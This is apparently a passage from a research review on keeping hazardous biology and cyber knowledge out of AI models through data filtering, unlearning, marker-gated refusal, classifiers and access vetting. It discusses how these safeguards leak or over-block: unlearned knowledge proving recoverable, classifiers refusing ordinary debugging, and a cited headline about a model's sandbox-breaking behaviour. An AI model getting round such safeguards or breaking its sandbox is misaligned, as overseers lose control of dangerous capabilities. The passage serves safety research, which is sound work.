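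A harm category may be harder to separate than any of these subjects. In Glarou and Jaggi's results, the damage was worst in the papers nearest to medicine. The part of virology that would help an attacker is closer to the rest of virology than medicine is to biology. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) notes that hazardous and harmless knowledge in such fields share vocabulary, concepts and causal structures.

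Filtering a narrower target also leaves more related material in the corpus. The strict Wikipedia filter could remove most of the material related to biology. A developer who removed only the most dangerous virology would keep the textbooks and thousands of ordinary papers, and the model would presumably learn much of the groundwork from them. Facts that appear in only a few documents are the exception, and these experiments may make removing them look harder than it is.

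Rathi and Radford caution that their classifier looks for text containing medical knowledge, which is only a proxy for text that makes a model better at medical tasks, so it may miss influential passages that do not look medical. They also found that models trained without medicine could tell medical text from other text, but were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease. Such a model could learn to refuse medical questions in general, but would struggle to refuse only the harmful ones, which is closer to what the policies require. Still, they consider filtering the safer option for dual-use knowledge as long as safeguards added after training remain easy to defeat, and they suggest giving approved users a separate, unfiltered model.

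A more direct test would repeat the Wikipedia comparison with a real harm category. Experts would label the target material. Researchers would then remove it from the training data, followed by ordinary virology and then the rest of microbiology, and measure at each stage what the model lost inside and outside the target. The 254-million-parameter Wikipedia models were not good enough at virology for the first removal to make a difference, and training several larger models from scratch would be expensive.

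## Can a trained model be made to forget a harm category alone?

Unlearning starts from a finished model, so a developer can try it without paying for another full training run and still keep the original. Li and colleagues suggest serving the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved users, such as virologists and security professionals, after checking who they are and why they want access.

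Much of the early work on making models forget was a response to privacy law. If someone asks a company to delete their data, a model trained on that data may still reproduce it, so most early methods tried to erase particular records or facts. A harm category is a harder target because nobody has a complete list of what belongs to it. The developer has some example documents and wants the model to lose the kind of knowledge they represent, including parts none of them mention, without losing anything else.

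### Scrambling a model's activations

Alongside WMDP, Li and colleagues developed an unlearning method called representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which they called CUT in the first version of their paper. Each layer of a language model turns every token into a list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses. RMU changes the model's parameters so that the activations turn into noise on hazardous text but stay the same on other text.

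The training objective has two parts:

loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

For each token in the forget set, the forget loss is ‖*h* − *c***u**‖², the squared distance between the altered model's activations *h* and a random direction **u**, fixed at the start and multiplied by a number *c*. For each token in the retain set, the retain loss is ‖*h* − *h*₀‖², where *h*₀ is the original model's activations. The method averages both losses over tokens, and α sets how strongly to protect the retained text. Training makes the activations on hazardous text abnormally large, so later layers process them poorly. The method changes only three layers.

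The team applied the method to biology and cybersecurity. They left out chemistry because they were less sure that the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability.

These are the results for CUT on two open models, in per cent. Random guessing scores 25 on every test.

| Test | 7 billion parameters, before and after | 34 billion parameters, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 65.5 → 29.3 | 76.3 → 30.9 |
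| WMDP cybersecurity | 42.9 → 24.9 | 45.8 → 29.2 |
| MMLU virology | 52.4 → 22.9 | 56.6 → 27.7 |
| MMLU computer security | 63.0 → 50.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 |
| MMLU college biology | 65.3 → 64.6 | 88.2 → 81.9 |
| MMLU college computer science | 50.0 → 47.0 | 67.0 → 52.0 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.5 → 57.0 | 72.9 → 69.0 |

This was a clear advance in 2024. The team also tried three older methods on the smaller model. After each one, the model still scored at least 43 per cent on WMDP biology, and its MMLU score fell by 7 to 17 points.

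But both models lost virtually all the introductory virology that MMLU measures, knowledge that a developer should keep under the team's own scheme. They lost much less college biology. The larger model lost 15 points in college computer science, so the damage extended well beyond security. RMU produced the same pattern, with large drops in virology and computer security and small ones in the two college subjects.

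A 29.5-point drop in virology lowers the overall MMLU score by only about a third of a point, because the subject accounts for 166 of the test's 14,042 questions.

The retain set probably explains much of the damage. Li and colleagues had collected papers on general biology and text on ordinary computing to use as the retain set, but RMU worked better with unrelated Wikipedia articles. When the retain set resembled the forget set, training on it tended to restore what the method was removing. With the Wikipedia articles, nothing in the training objective penalizes the loss of introductory virology.

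The same problem occurs with harmless subjects. When the team used RMU to remove international and professional law, the score on jurisprudence fell from 71.3 to 37.0 per cent. Removing economics lowered the econometrics score by only about four points, so the effect on neighbouring subjects varies widely.

The models in these tests are now several generations old. *Mark, Don't Erase* reports a more recent comparison, in which the amount RMU lowered scores on other subjects varied widely between models. On Qwen2.5-14B, RMU cut the WMDP biology score from 79.2 to 22.9 per cent and lowered the average score across biology, virology and non-science subjects by 7 points. On Llama 3.1-8B and Phi-4-14B, it lowered that average by about 20 points and left more of the WMDP knowledge in place. The comparison comes from researchers proposing a rival method, although they tuned RMU separately for each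 model.

### Facts that appear in both sets

Dividing the data into a forget set and a retain set makes it easy to assume that no fact appears in both. This usual assumption can be written as *K*<sub>f</sub> ∩ *K*<sub>r</sub> = ∅, where *K*<sub>f</sub> is the knowledge in the forget set and *K*<sub>r</sub> is the knowledge in the retain set.

Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called DUSK to test unlearning when the text to be forgotten shares information with the text to be kept. They invented 120 professors, so that no model could have read about them before, and described them in five documents written in different styles, including an interview, a career timeline and a list. Sixty of the professors appear in all five documents, and each document also describes 12 who appear nowhere else.

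The timeline is the forget set, and the other four documents are the retain set. A perfect method would remove the timeline's exact wording and all knowledge of the 12 professors who appear only there, while preserving knowledge of the other 108. The model should therefore still know about five sixths of the professors in the timeline.

The team tested nine unlearning methods. Most could remove the wording, but they often failed to erase the knowledge unique to the timeline without damaging the shared facts.

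DUSK is a cleaner test than any harm category allows, because Jeung and colleagues know exactly which facts are in which document. A real forget set of virology papers repeats a great deal of textbook material, and nobody has counted how much. DUSK also keeps any fact that another document supports, a rule that suits copyright better than weapons, since a dangerous fact is just as dangerous when it appears in ten papers. Someone applying a weapons policy would have to decide which of the shared facts to remove, and couldn't do that from the overlap between documents.

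Average scores can hide poor results on both the examples a model should forget and those it should retain. *Machine Unlearning Under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates retained examples that are closely related to the forget set from more distant ones, because performance tends to drop on the closely related ones. A typical task in the paper is to make an image classifier forget one subclass within a broader class.

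Cheng and colleagues then tried to repair the damage to the closely related examples while holding the average loss on the forget set steady. Accuracy on the forget set rose anyway, because the model was getting some of the forgotten examples right again while doing even worse on others, which kept the average loss the same. They fixed this by also constraining how the losses were distributed. A developer who tracked only a model's average hazardous knowledge could miss a similar recovery of a few important facts.

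### Changing the entanglement inside the model

Researchers have long suspected that unlearning causes this damage because the model uses the same internal structure for both kinds of knowledge. The earlier evidence was indirect, from studies that took a single model and varied either the data to be forgotten or the unlearning method. But some data may be harder to remove for other reasons, such as how often its facts appeared in training, so a worse result is hard to attribute to shared structure.

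Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, varied the model while keeping the data and methods the same. They trained six 254-million-parameter models on English Wikipedia. To separate biology from other subjects, they used selective gradient masking, which confines what a model learns from labelled articles to a reserved part of the network. They applied it during the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 per cent of training and, unlike the technique's inventors, kept the reserved part afterwards.

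More masking produced more separation between the models' activations on biology and on other text, by all three measures used. The team then applied three unlearning methods to every model and compared the damage at the same amount of forgetting, a rise of 0.4 in the loss on biology. This rise makes the average biology token about 1.5 times less likely (*e*<sup>0.4</sup> ≈ 1.5).

| Method | What it does | Damage to unrelated subjects, most separated models against least | Damage to medicine, chemistry and earth science |
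|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | Makes biology text less likely while training on other text | About 4 times lower | About 4 times lower |
| Weight divergence | Trains on other text while pushing parameters away from their old values | About 1.3 times lower, within overlapping error ranges | Slightly lower, within overlapping error ranges |
| RMU | Scrambles activations on biology text | About 4 times lower | No clear difference |

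The forget set and the methods were the same for every model, so neither can explain the differences between models. This makes the experiment considerably better evidence that entanglement causes damage than any earlier work. It isn't conclusive, because masking may also have changed other properties of the models, as Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge. For example, it may have affected how well the models learned biology. The practical gain also depends on the method. RMU did so little damage to these models that a fourfold reduction makes little practical difference.

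WMDP's biology questions are closer to a harm category than biology as a whole is. *Mark, Don't Erase* compares Qwen2.5-14B's activations on these questions with its activations on MMLU's virology questions. When the researchers reduced the activations to their two main dimensions, 43 per cent of the virology questions fell inside the region that held 90 per cent of the WMDP questions. Reducing 5,120 dimensions to two may exaggerate the overlap. Still, if the Wikipedia result carries over, removing the knowledge that WMDP tests should also damage the model's knowledge of virology.

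A developer could reduce the expense of unlearning by separating the knowledge during pretraining, as Wybitul and colleagues did. But that requires labels for the target documents before training, and much of the appeal of unlearning is being able to decide later what to remove.

### What counts as forgetting

*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) objects that the policies address capabilities, while unlearning targets knowledge. A capability can come from combining several pieces of knowledge from different fields, each harmless by itself. A model that has lost one way to reach a harmful result might also find another using the knowledge that remains.

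Barez and colleagues rank what a model might be made to forget by how hard it is to remove. The effect of particular training examples is easiest, and general knowledge spread over many documents is harder. Hardest are knowledge that is dangerous only in some contexts and abilities that combine several basic skills. They consider privacy the most promising use of unlearning, because a company can identify the data it has to remove.

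The objection about capabilities also applies to data filtering. Removal can still help, because a model that has to rebuild a missing step has more chances to go wrong. But a low score on the removed facts is poor evidence about a capability that a strong model could rebuild.

Removing dual-use knowledge may also weaken other safeguards. Barez and colleagues point out that a model without a detailed understanding of security flaws may fail to notice them, or may introduce them into code it writes. Repeated removals also accumulate damage, because each one starts from a model that the previous one damaged. Companies have revised their definitions of harm within months, so repeated removals could be common. A developer could avoid the accumulation by restarting from the original model each time and removing all the targeted knowledge again.

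Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, draw lessons for AI policy from the gap between what people want from unlearning and what it does. A policy might require that a model not help someone build a weapon, while RMU makes the model's activations noisy on text that resembles a set of papers. That noise may sometimes prevent the model from helping, but an unlearning score can't establish that it does.

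It is also unclear whether RMU removes knowledge. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the right answers from the unlearned models' activations, and these did only slightly better than chance, which they took as a sign that the knowledge was not merely hidden. But they also say that RMU perhaps obscures knowledge more than it removes it, because it changes so few layers. Barez and colleagues cite later work that attributes much of the effect to noise that the altered model adds when it detects a harmful context. If so, RMU works partly by detecting topics, which could explain why the model loses introductory virology along with the advanced kind. Knowledge that a model appeared to have unlearned has often been recoverable.

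### Working at the boundary

One reply to these criticisms is to give the unlearning method both harmful and harmless examples. *ConceptGuard* (2026) provides 2,583 pairs of harmful and harmless items covering 68 dual-use concepts, most often cybersecurity, social engineering and disinformation. Both items in a pair involve the same concept, so a method can't succeed by recognizing the subject alone. These pairs are closer to the policies' definitions of harm than a forget set of virology papers is.

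Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, uses the harmless items to limit what unlearning may change. The method records a model's activations on the harmless questions and finds the main directions in which they vary. If the columns of a matrix *V* are those directions, the matrix

*P* = *I* − *VV*<sup>T</sup>

removes them from any activation it multiplies. For an activation *h* made up entirely of those directions, *Ph* = 0. Ronchetti then lets unlearning change a layer's weights only by an amount of the form Δ*W P*. The change has no effect on *h* because Δ*W P h* = 0, but it can still affect activations that point elsewhere.

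In the layers that Ronchetti chose to alter, 8 per cent of the dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of the variation on harmless questions, which left plenty of room for unlearning in the rest. But the results on four small models suggest that the method mostly didn't use that room to remove knowledge.

| Model | Harmful requests answered | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.5% → 3.9% | 49.3% → 48.0% | 73.9% → 72.9% |
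| Gemma-3-4B | 30.6% → 23.3% | 41.1% → 40.6% | 57.1% → 56.3% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 98.8% → 99.6% | 42.7% → 42.1% | 58.0% → 58.2% |
| Granite-4.2-3B | 78.0% → 66.9% | 38.4% → 28.1% | 52.4% → 32.3% |

Qwen became much more likely to refuse harmful requests, but its WMDP score barely changed. SmolLM3 almost never refused anything before or after the method was applied. Ronchetti concludes that the method mainly steers a model towards refusals it already tends to make, without removing the facts it knows. Only Granite lost a substantial part of its WMDP knowledge, and its general knowledge score also fell by 20 points.

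All four models still answered at least 99.6 per cent of the harmless requests, but this measure counts answers whether or not they are correct. Granite scored 99.8 per cent on it even after its MMLU score collapsed. Ronchetti did not compare the method with RMU or test it on a large model.

### Marking instead of erasing

*Mark, Don't Erase*, a paper from NAVER AI Lab, proposes controlling when a model uses hazardous knowledge instead of making the model forget it. Its method, Token Inoculation, continues a model's pretraining on text in which a special marker precedes each hazardous sentence. It then trains the model to answer hazardous questions when the marker is present and to refuse them when it is absent. The company that runs the model never gives the public the marker, so the model should refuse by default.

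Qwen2.5-14B answered questions that had no multiple-choice options, and language models graded its replies. A reply counted as actionable if at least one of three graders found practical detail in it, even when the reply was wrong.

| Version of the model | WMDP biology: correct | WMDP biology: refused | WMDP biology: actionable | MMLU virology: correct | MMLU virology: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
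| Original | 42.7% | 0.5% | 45.0% | 34.3% | 0% |
| Token Inoculation | 5.3% | 87.9% | 6.9% | 29.5% | 30.1% |
| Refusal training only | 2.0% | 94.7% | 3.5% | 21.7% | 48.2% |
| RMU | 8.4% | 0.4% | 13.8% | 24.7% | 0% |

Token Inoculation preserved the most virology knowledge of the three methods, though the model still refused almost a third of those introductory questions. The model trained only to refuse gave less actionable detail but also retained less virology knowledge. Most of the RMU model's replies were wrong answers rather than refusals, and about one in seven of its replies still contained practical detail. A multiple-choice test would count such replies as forgotten knowledge.

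The researchers also varied how many of the hazardous answers in the training data were correct. Models that kept more hazardous knowledge were better at refusing the hazardous questions while still answering ordinary virology questions, with a rank correlation of 0.54 over 24 runs. This supports the concern of Barez and colleagues about blind spots, since a model may need to know what is dangerous to refuse only that.

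Because the model keeps the knowledge, the method protects only models that a company runs on its own servers, and only while the company controls the marker. Someone must also decide which sentences are hazardous. The researchers scored each sentence by how closely its wording resembled one set of keywords rather than another, and marked those above a threshold. A high threshold left too much hazardous knowledge available, and a low one made the model worse at virology.

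The best threshold marked about 40 per cent of the sentences when the researchers tested the model with multiple-choice questions, and about 65 per cent when the model had to write its own answers. The papers were the same in both cases, so the best threshold depended partly on the form of the test. The researchers add that it will also differ between deployments, and that they can't yet change it without marking the text again and retraining the model.

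## Can offensive cyber knowledge be told apart from programming and defence?

Most of the removal experiments so far targeted biology or medicine. Cybersecurity may be harder to separate from the subjects around it, because attackers and defenders both start by working out how a system can be misused. Suppose a programmer notices that a clinic's booking system lets one patient open another patient's records. This is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone do what the system should prevent. To write a patch that fixes the flaw, the programmer has to understand how someone could misuse it. A thief would need the same understanding to write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw.

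Noticing a security flaw mostly takes general knowledge of how programs work, which a model learns from ordinary code and manuals. Using that knowledge to cause harm also doesn't require a laboratory. An exploit is software, so a model that writes software well may be able to produce one.

Anthropic encountered this overlap in Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too capable at cybersecurity for general release in April 2026. According to Security Point Break (2026), the company found that the improvements that helped the model find and fix vulnerabilities also helped it exploit them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, nevertheless treats finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits as separate abilities. If a model can have one ability without the other, a developer might be able to suppress only one of them.

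### The stages of an attack

For the cybersecurity part of WMDP, Li and colleagues divided the field into the stages of an attack: gathering information about a target, finding weaknesses and preparing to use them, breaking in, and keeping control afterwards. They concentrated on the second stage because it is often the hardest and language models might help a lot with it. Attack and defence also overlap most at this stage. Some of the questions test whether a model can reason about code or interpret the structure of a file, which programmers also do when they debug.

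The team's hazard levels have the same problem. The middle level, which covers knowledge that a developer should measure and remove, includes reverse engineering, or working out how a finished program operates without its original code. Security teams use reverse engineering to study malicious software, and Anthropic now lists that work as benign. The first version of the team's unlearning method used "penetration testing" as one of the keywords for what a model should forget, though penetration testers attack a system with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses before a criminal does.

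Li and colleagues tried to limit the damage by writing mostly about offensive knowledge, but they still warn that removing dual-use knowledge, especially in cybersecurity, "may harm defenders as much as attackers".

A document's source is less help in sorting cybersecurity material than biology material. The biology forget set came from research papers, while for cybersecurity the team searched GitHub, where programmers store and share code, and kept the passages most relevant to the test. GitHub hosts attack tools, defence tools and ordinary software.

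The unlearning results allow a rough comparison of the two categories. The table shows the share of each MMLU score that the 34-billion-parameter model lost, counting only points above the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

| Knowledge removed | Loss in the nearest subject | Loss in the wider discipline |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Virology: 91% | College biology: 10% |
| Cybersecurity | Computer security: 64% | College computer science: 36% |

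In the subject nearest the removed knowledge, performance fell less for computing than for biology, but in the wider discipline it fell more. This gives limited support to the idea that security knowledge is unusually close to general programming, since each of the two computing subjects has only 100 questions and the team removed both categories from the same model.

Some evidence suggests that security writing can be separated from the rest of a corpus. Roland and colleagues removed cybersecurity text with little harm to performance on a general mixture that included code. But a model without security vocabulary might still spot a flaw in a program it was debugging.

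### The dispute over "intrusion software"

Governments have tried to make a similar distinction in export controls. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary agreement among about 40 states to coordinate their export controls on arms and dual-use goods. In December 2013 its members added controls relating to "intrusion software". The Christian Science Monitor attributes the decision to growing sales of surveillance software to oppressive regimes, which used it to spy on dissidents.

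According to eWeek's *Tech Allies Lobby to Keep U.S. Rule From Fettering Security Research*, the definition covers programs that evade detection tools or protective countermeasures and that also extract data, change data or run code from outside. It is based on what the software does, regardless of who uses it or whether the computer's owner has agreed. A penetration tester checking a bank's defences may need a program that fits the definition exactly.

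The controls applied to the products and knowledge around intrusion software, not to the software itself. In May 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2015), part of the US Commerce Department, published a draft rule to implement them. It covered systems for creating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. In export law "technology" includes technical information, so a researcher might have needed a licence to share such information with a colleague abroad.

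Security researchers objected strongly. Bratus (2015), a computer security researcher at Dartmouth College, told the Bureau that the wording was vague and too broad, and would damage American cyber-defence companies and researchers. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2015) describes a fear that the rule would stifle the international exchanges researchers rely on to counter new threats. eWeek reports that the sponsor of Pwn2Own, a contest in which researchers demonstrate flaws so that manufacturers can fix them, had already cancelled an event in Japan because licences were hard to get in time.

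Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015) interprets the controls much more narrowly, as placing no restrictions on researching, developing or selling exploits. The Bureau issued a clarification in June, but Bratus replied that it left the wording broad and ambiguous. The controls excluded exploits but covered the information needed to develop intrusion software, so someone explaining how an exploit works could easily be unsure which of the two they were sending.

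The United States never put that draft into force. In December 2017 the Wassenaar states exempted technology exchanged to respond to a cyber incident or to report a vulnerability to those who can fix it. The Commerce Department published a new rule in 2021, which took effect in March 2022 and included a broad licence exception for cybersecurity exports. Exporters can't use the exception if they know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the item against a computer system without its owner's authorization.

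The negotiators therefore kept a technical definition that covered defensive work, then exempted most of that work based on purpose, recipient and permission. Inspecting the software would not have revealed any of these.

### Anthropic's four categories

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is the public version, and Mythos is for vetted users. When Fable returned in July after a temporary withdrawal, Anthropic published a detailed account of what its cyber classifiers should block.

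| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Extortion software, physical sabotage, moving stolen data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't | Block until there are better controls on who has access |
| Low-risk dual use | Gathering public information, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as a precaution |
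| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, education | Allow |

The prohibited actions help attackers far more than defenders, although Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly use some of them. For high-risk dual use, the company accepts that a legitimate action and a harmful one can be the same, differing only in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization".

Finding vulnerabilities can fall into the high-risk or low-risk category, depending on what other models can do. If a competitor releases a model that can find a certain kind of flaw, a request for Fable to find that kind of flaw moves from high risk to low risk with no change in wording. The baselines in the company policies work similarly.

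The benign category also includes security practices that people can learn from textbooks or Wikipedia. Much of the security text in a training corpus is presumably like this, so a filter using the same categories would keep it.

According to the Anthropic system card for Fable 5.1, the classifiers use a probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activations, to screen every conversation and pass anything related to cybersecurity to a separate language model. The probe's verdict and the language model's verdict together determine whether to block. In effect, the probe selects conversations by subject before the language model sorts them by action.

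### Where the line moved in 2026

At launch the classifiers were deliberately cautious. The Hacker News (2026) reports that they intervened in under 5 per cent of sessions, including both justified blocks and mistakes. A stricter classifier followed in July. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic admitted this classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Debugging is on the company's benign list, so these flags were errors by its own standard.

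In September, with Fable 5.1, Anthropic began letting all users look for vulnerabilities in source code, the form of a program that people write and read. Fable still refuses to develop exploits or to look for vulnerabilities in compiled binaries, the translated form that a computer runs. Anthropic distinguishes source code from binaries because defenders usually have the source code of their own software, while attackers often have only the binary.

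Having the source code is thus rough evidence that a user has a right to examine the program. But anyone, including an attacker, can download the source code of open-source software, and a company that wants to check a product it has bought may have only the binary. Anthropic accepts that some requests from users who have only the binary are innocent.

ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 'sets a new standard for coding'* reports that the new safeguards reduced false positives by 60 per cent. Anthropic counts a block as a false positive only if it didn't intend the classifier to block that use, so the figure doesn't count it as an error when Fable turns away a penetration tester with a signed contract. In a related test on defensive coding, a language model classified which sessions were purely defensive, so that result also depends on the model's labels.

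The classifiers also seem to affect ordinary programming. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical parameters, but paddo (2026), a software developer, notes in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks. Anthropic attributes the gap to its cyber safeguards. When they flag a request, an older, weaker model usually answers it. paddo says the affected tasks have nothing to do with cybersecurity.

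Some of this damage came from imprecise classifiers rather than a real overlap between attack and programming. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55 per cent fewer requests than its predecessor in early tests. Anthropic considers its safeguards just as strong. If they are, more than half of the earlier blocks were unnecessary for safety. The 55 per cent figure counts all blocked requests, so it can't be combined with the 60 per cent for Fable 5.1.

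### Lowering cyber ability in training

Classifiers leave cyber ability in the model, but Anthropic has also tried to limit it during training. In its April 2026 announcement of Claude Opus 4.7, it said it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities", meaning cyber ability relative to others. The announcement also reports notable gains in advanced software engineering, a promising sign, but it gives no method and no measurement of the effect. Opus 4.7 was weaker at cybersecurity than Mythos Preview, but it was also less capable in general, so the comparison doesn't show that the effort worked.

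The next two Opus models provide better evidence. *Introducing Claude Opus 5* says that Anthropic deliberately avoided training Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on cyber tasks. Opus 5 still improved substantially at them, which Anthropic attributes to its greater general ability. It was also the best model at the time on Frontier-Bench, a software engineering test, where it more than doubled Opus 4.8's score. The system card for the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 likewise attributes any cyber skill to general capabilities rather than targeted training.

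Two of Anthropic's tests separate finding flaws from exploiting them. In the OSS-Fuzz test, a model starts from about 830 points in 228 open-source projects, looks for new vulnerabilities, and tries to develop them into exploits. In the Firefox test, a model receives known crashes in a version of the browser and tries to turn them into working exploits.

| Result | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
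|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: attempts that found a flaw | 79.4% | 80.0% | 78.7% |
| OSS-Fuzz: top scores for exploitation | 4 | 13 | 17 |
| Firefox: working exploits in 250 attempts | 131 | 221 | 245 |

Opus 5 found flaws as often as the Mythos models but exploited them much less often. This supports Epoch AI's distinction between the two abilities and gives Anthropic some empirical basis for allowing models to find flaws while blocking them from exploiting them. Because Opus 5 is weaker at exploitation, Anthropic gave it looser classifiers, which it expected to intervene about 85 per cent less often than those on Fable 5.

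The abilities don't separate cleanly, though. In the Firefox test, Opus 5 earned at least half marks in 87.2 per cent of attempts, close to the 90.0 per cent for Mythos 5. It fell behind mainly in completing exploits, but it still completed 131 without practice on cyber tasks. The test left out some of the browser's usual protections, so these exploits might not work against an ordinary user.

It is also unclear why Opus 5 fell behind. It is a different model from Fable 5 and sells for half the price, so it may be less able to finish long, difficult work. An experiment to find out would train the same model twice, with and without the cyber tasks, and compare the two versions on exploitation and coding. Anthropic hasn't published one. Leaving out cyber tasks is also different from filtering the corpus. "Cyber tasks" probably refers to exercises that a model practises after pretraining, and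 Anthropic doesn't mention removing any text about security.

So far, the attempt to limit cyber ability while improving coding has produced a model that codes better, finds flaws about as well as the most capable models, and lags only in exploitation. This is close to ideal for a defender, but discouraging for a developer who wanted to remove the whole category.

### Subject, action and authorization

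All three ways of drawing the boundary are in use at Anthropic, but they require different information.

| Boundary | Example of its use | Can a filter read it from a training document? |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The probe that flags anything related to cybersecurity | Usually |
| Action | Allowing a search for flaws but blocking exploits | Sometimes |
| Authorization | Access for verified penetration testers | No |

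Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) shows how much evidence is needed to establish that cyber work is authorized. An individual with photo identification can apply for help with work such as analysing malicious software and confirming vulnerabilities. Only organizations can apply to use the models for penetration testing or developing exploits. A testing firm has to supply proof such as an accreditation, and a company's own team has to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications to test the most critical infrastructure.

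This approach can distinguish a tester from a thief making the same request, which sorting requests by subject or action can't do. But independent researchers can't get access for exploit development, however good their reasons, and small firms need more paperwork than established ones. Anthropic also relies on an organization's word that each test has permission. Some actions, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks, are prohibited even for approved users, so authorization supplements the boundary based on action.

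Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes another option, in which products give customers only a defensive result, such as a patch or a security alert, without direct access to the model. This depends less on trusting the customers, because they can't steer the model towards an attack.

A pretraining filter has much less information to work with. It can usually recognize that a document is about security, but removing all such documents would take out the textbooks, incident reports and advice on safe programming that defenders need. Most of the general programming material from which Opus 5 apparently learned to find flaws would remain.

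Filtering by action would be more precise if each document supported only one action. Some do, and a filter could probably recognize a collection of finished attack tools. But Anthropic notes that attackers can sometimes build an exploit from a public vulnerability report or a security patch. People write both to get flaws repaired, and software projects contain huge numbers of them. A filter that removed every patch an attacker might learn from would also remove many of the examples that teach a model to write secure code.

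A filter on the training corpus cannot determine whether a future user of the model will have permission to test a system. A penetration test report in the corpus may state that the client agreed to the test, but that agreement covered only the testers and a particular set of systems.

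## What happens when the training data are genomes and proteins?

Text filters have to infer a document's subject from its wording. Some AI models are trained on biological sequences instead of text, and the databases that hold those sequences usually record which organism each one came from. A developer can therefore exclude a whole group of organisms by label, without a keyword list.

A DNA molecule is a chain of four kinds of unit, called nucleotides, and a protein is a chain built mostly from 20 kinds of amino acid. Researchers write both as strings of letters and train models on them much as they would on text. *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* explains that Evo 2, a DNA model, learns to predict the next nucleotide in a sequence. Most protein models in the widely used ESM family learn to fill in hidden amino acids. Natural selection tends to remove changes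 that break a protein, so a model that predicts the hidden amino acids well has also learned something about which changes a protein can tolerate. Scientists use these models to predict the effects of mutations and to design new proteins.

The labels in these corpora follow taxonomy, the classification of organisms into species, families and larger groups. Taxonomy has no group for dangerous organisms, so a developer who wants to exclude a harm category has to pick the biological groups that come closest to it.

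### The exclusions in Evo 2 and ESM3-open

Evo 2 trained on 9.3 trillion nucleotides from more than 128,000 genomes. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025) says the developers excluded "pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms" for safety reasons. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) describes a narrower rule, under which the developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals, plants and fungi). This rule doesn't cover bacteria that make people ill, because they are pathogens but not viruses.

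As a substitute for "biological weapons", the rule is both too broad and too narrow. It removes viruses that infect only plants or fungi, that cause mild illness, or that vaccine researchers need to study, but it keeps bacteria and the bacteriophages that infect them.

ESM3-open is an open-weight protein model for non-commercial use. EvolutionaryScale's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1* says that the company removed data related to viruses and some proteins from organisms on the US list of Select Agents and Toxins, which names the organisms and toxins under the tightest controls. The company mainly targeted viral proteins that resemble almost nothing outside viruses, so some viral proteins remained. It also filtered potentially harmful keywords from the part of the model that describes what proteins do. Its filters therefore combined a taxonomic group, a regulatory list and a set of words.

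"Viral" is a broad label. *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models* (Bigot, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) counts about 390,000 groups of similar viral proteins in the database behind the ESM models. Around 266,000 of them (68 per cent) came from bacteriophages, which infect bacteria. *Protein Set Transformer* presents a model deliberately trained on viruses and judges its biosecurity risk to be low, partly because only 0.2 per cent of the training viruses infect humans.

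Such a broad rule has practical advantages. Outsiders can understand and check it, and the developer doesn't have to publish its own ranking of dangerous viruses. It also removes little data, since cellular proteins outnumber viral ones in the ESM database by about 119 to 1. But how much protection it gives depends on which other models are available. Of the ESM models that Bigot and colleagues compared, only ESM3-open was trained without viral sequences, and anyone can download the older ESM-2.

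### Why a low score was hard to interpret

Both filtered models do poorly on viruses, but this doesn't show how much the filters achieved, because protein models do worse on viruses even without filtering. *Intrinsic dataset features drive mutational effect prediction by protein language models* reports that ESM-2, which had viral proteins in its training data, predicts the effects of mutations less accurately for viral proteins than for cellular ones.

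Bigot and colleagues measured the difference with perplexity, *e*<sup>ℓ</sup>, where ℓ is the model's average loss on hidden amino acids. A model that always guesses evenly among the 20 amino acids has a perplexity of 20, and a perfect model has a perplexity of 1. One unfiltered ESM model had a median perplexity of 3.2 on cellular proteins, 5.3 on cellular proteins released after it was trained, and 15.3 on viral proteins. The model therefore did far better on cellular proteins it had never seen than on viral proteins, even though its training data included viruses. Bigot and colleagues attribute the gap to the different evolutionary pressures on viruses as well as to the shortage of viral examples.

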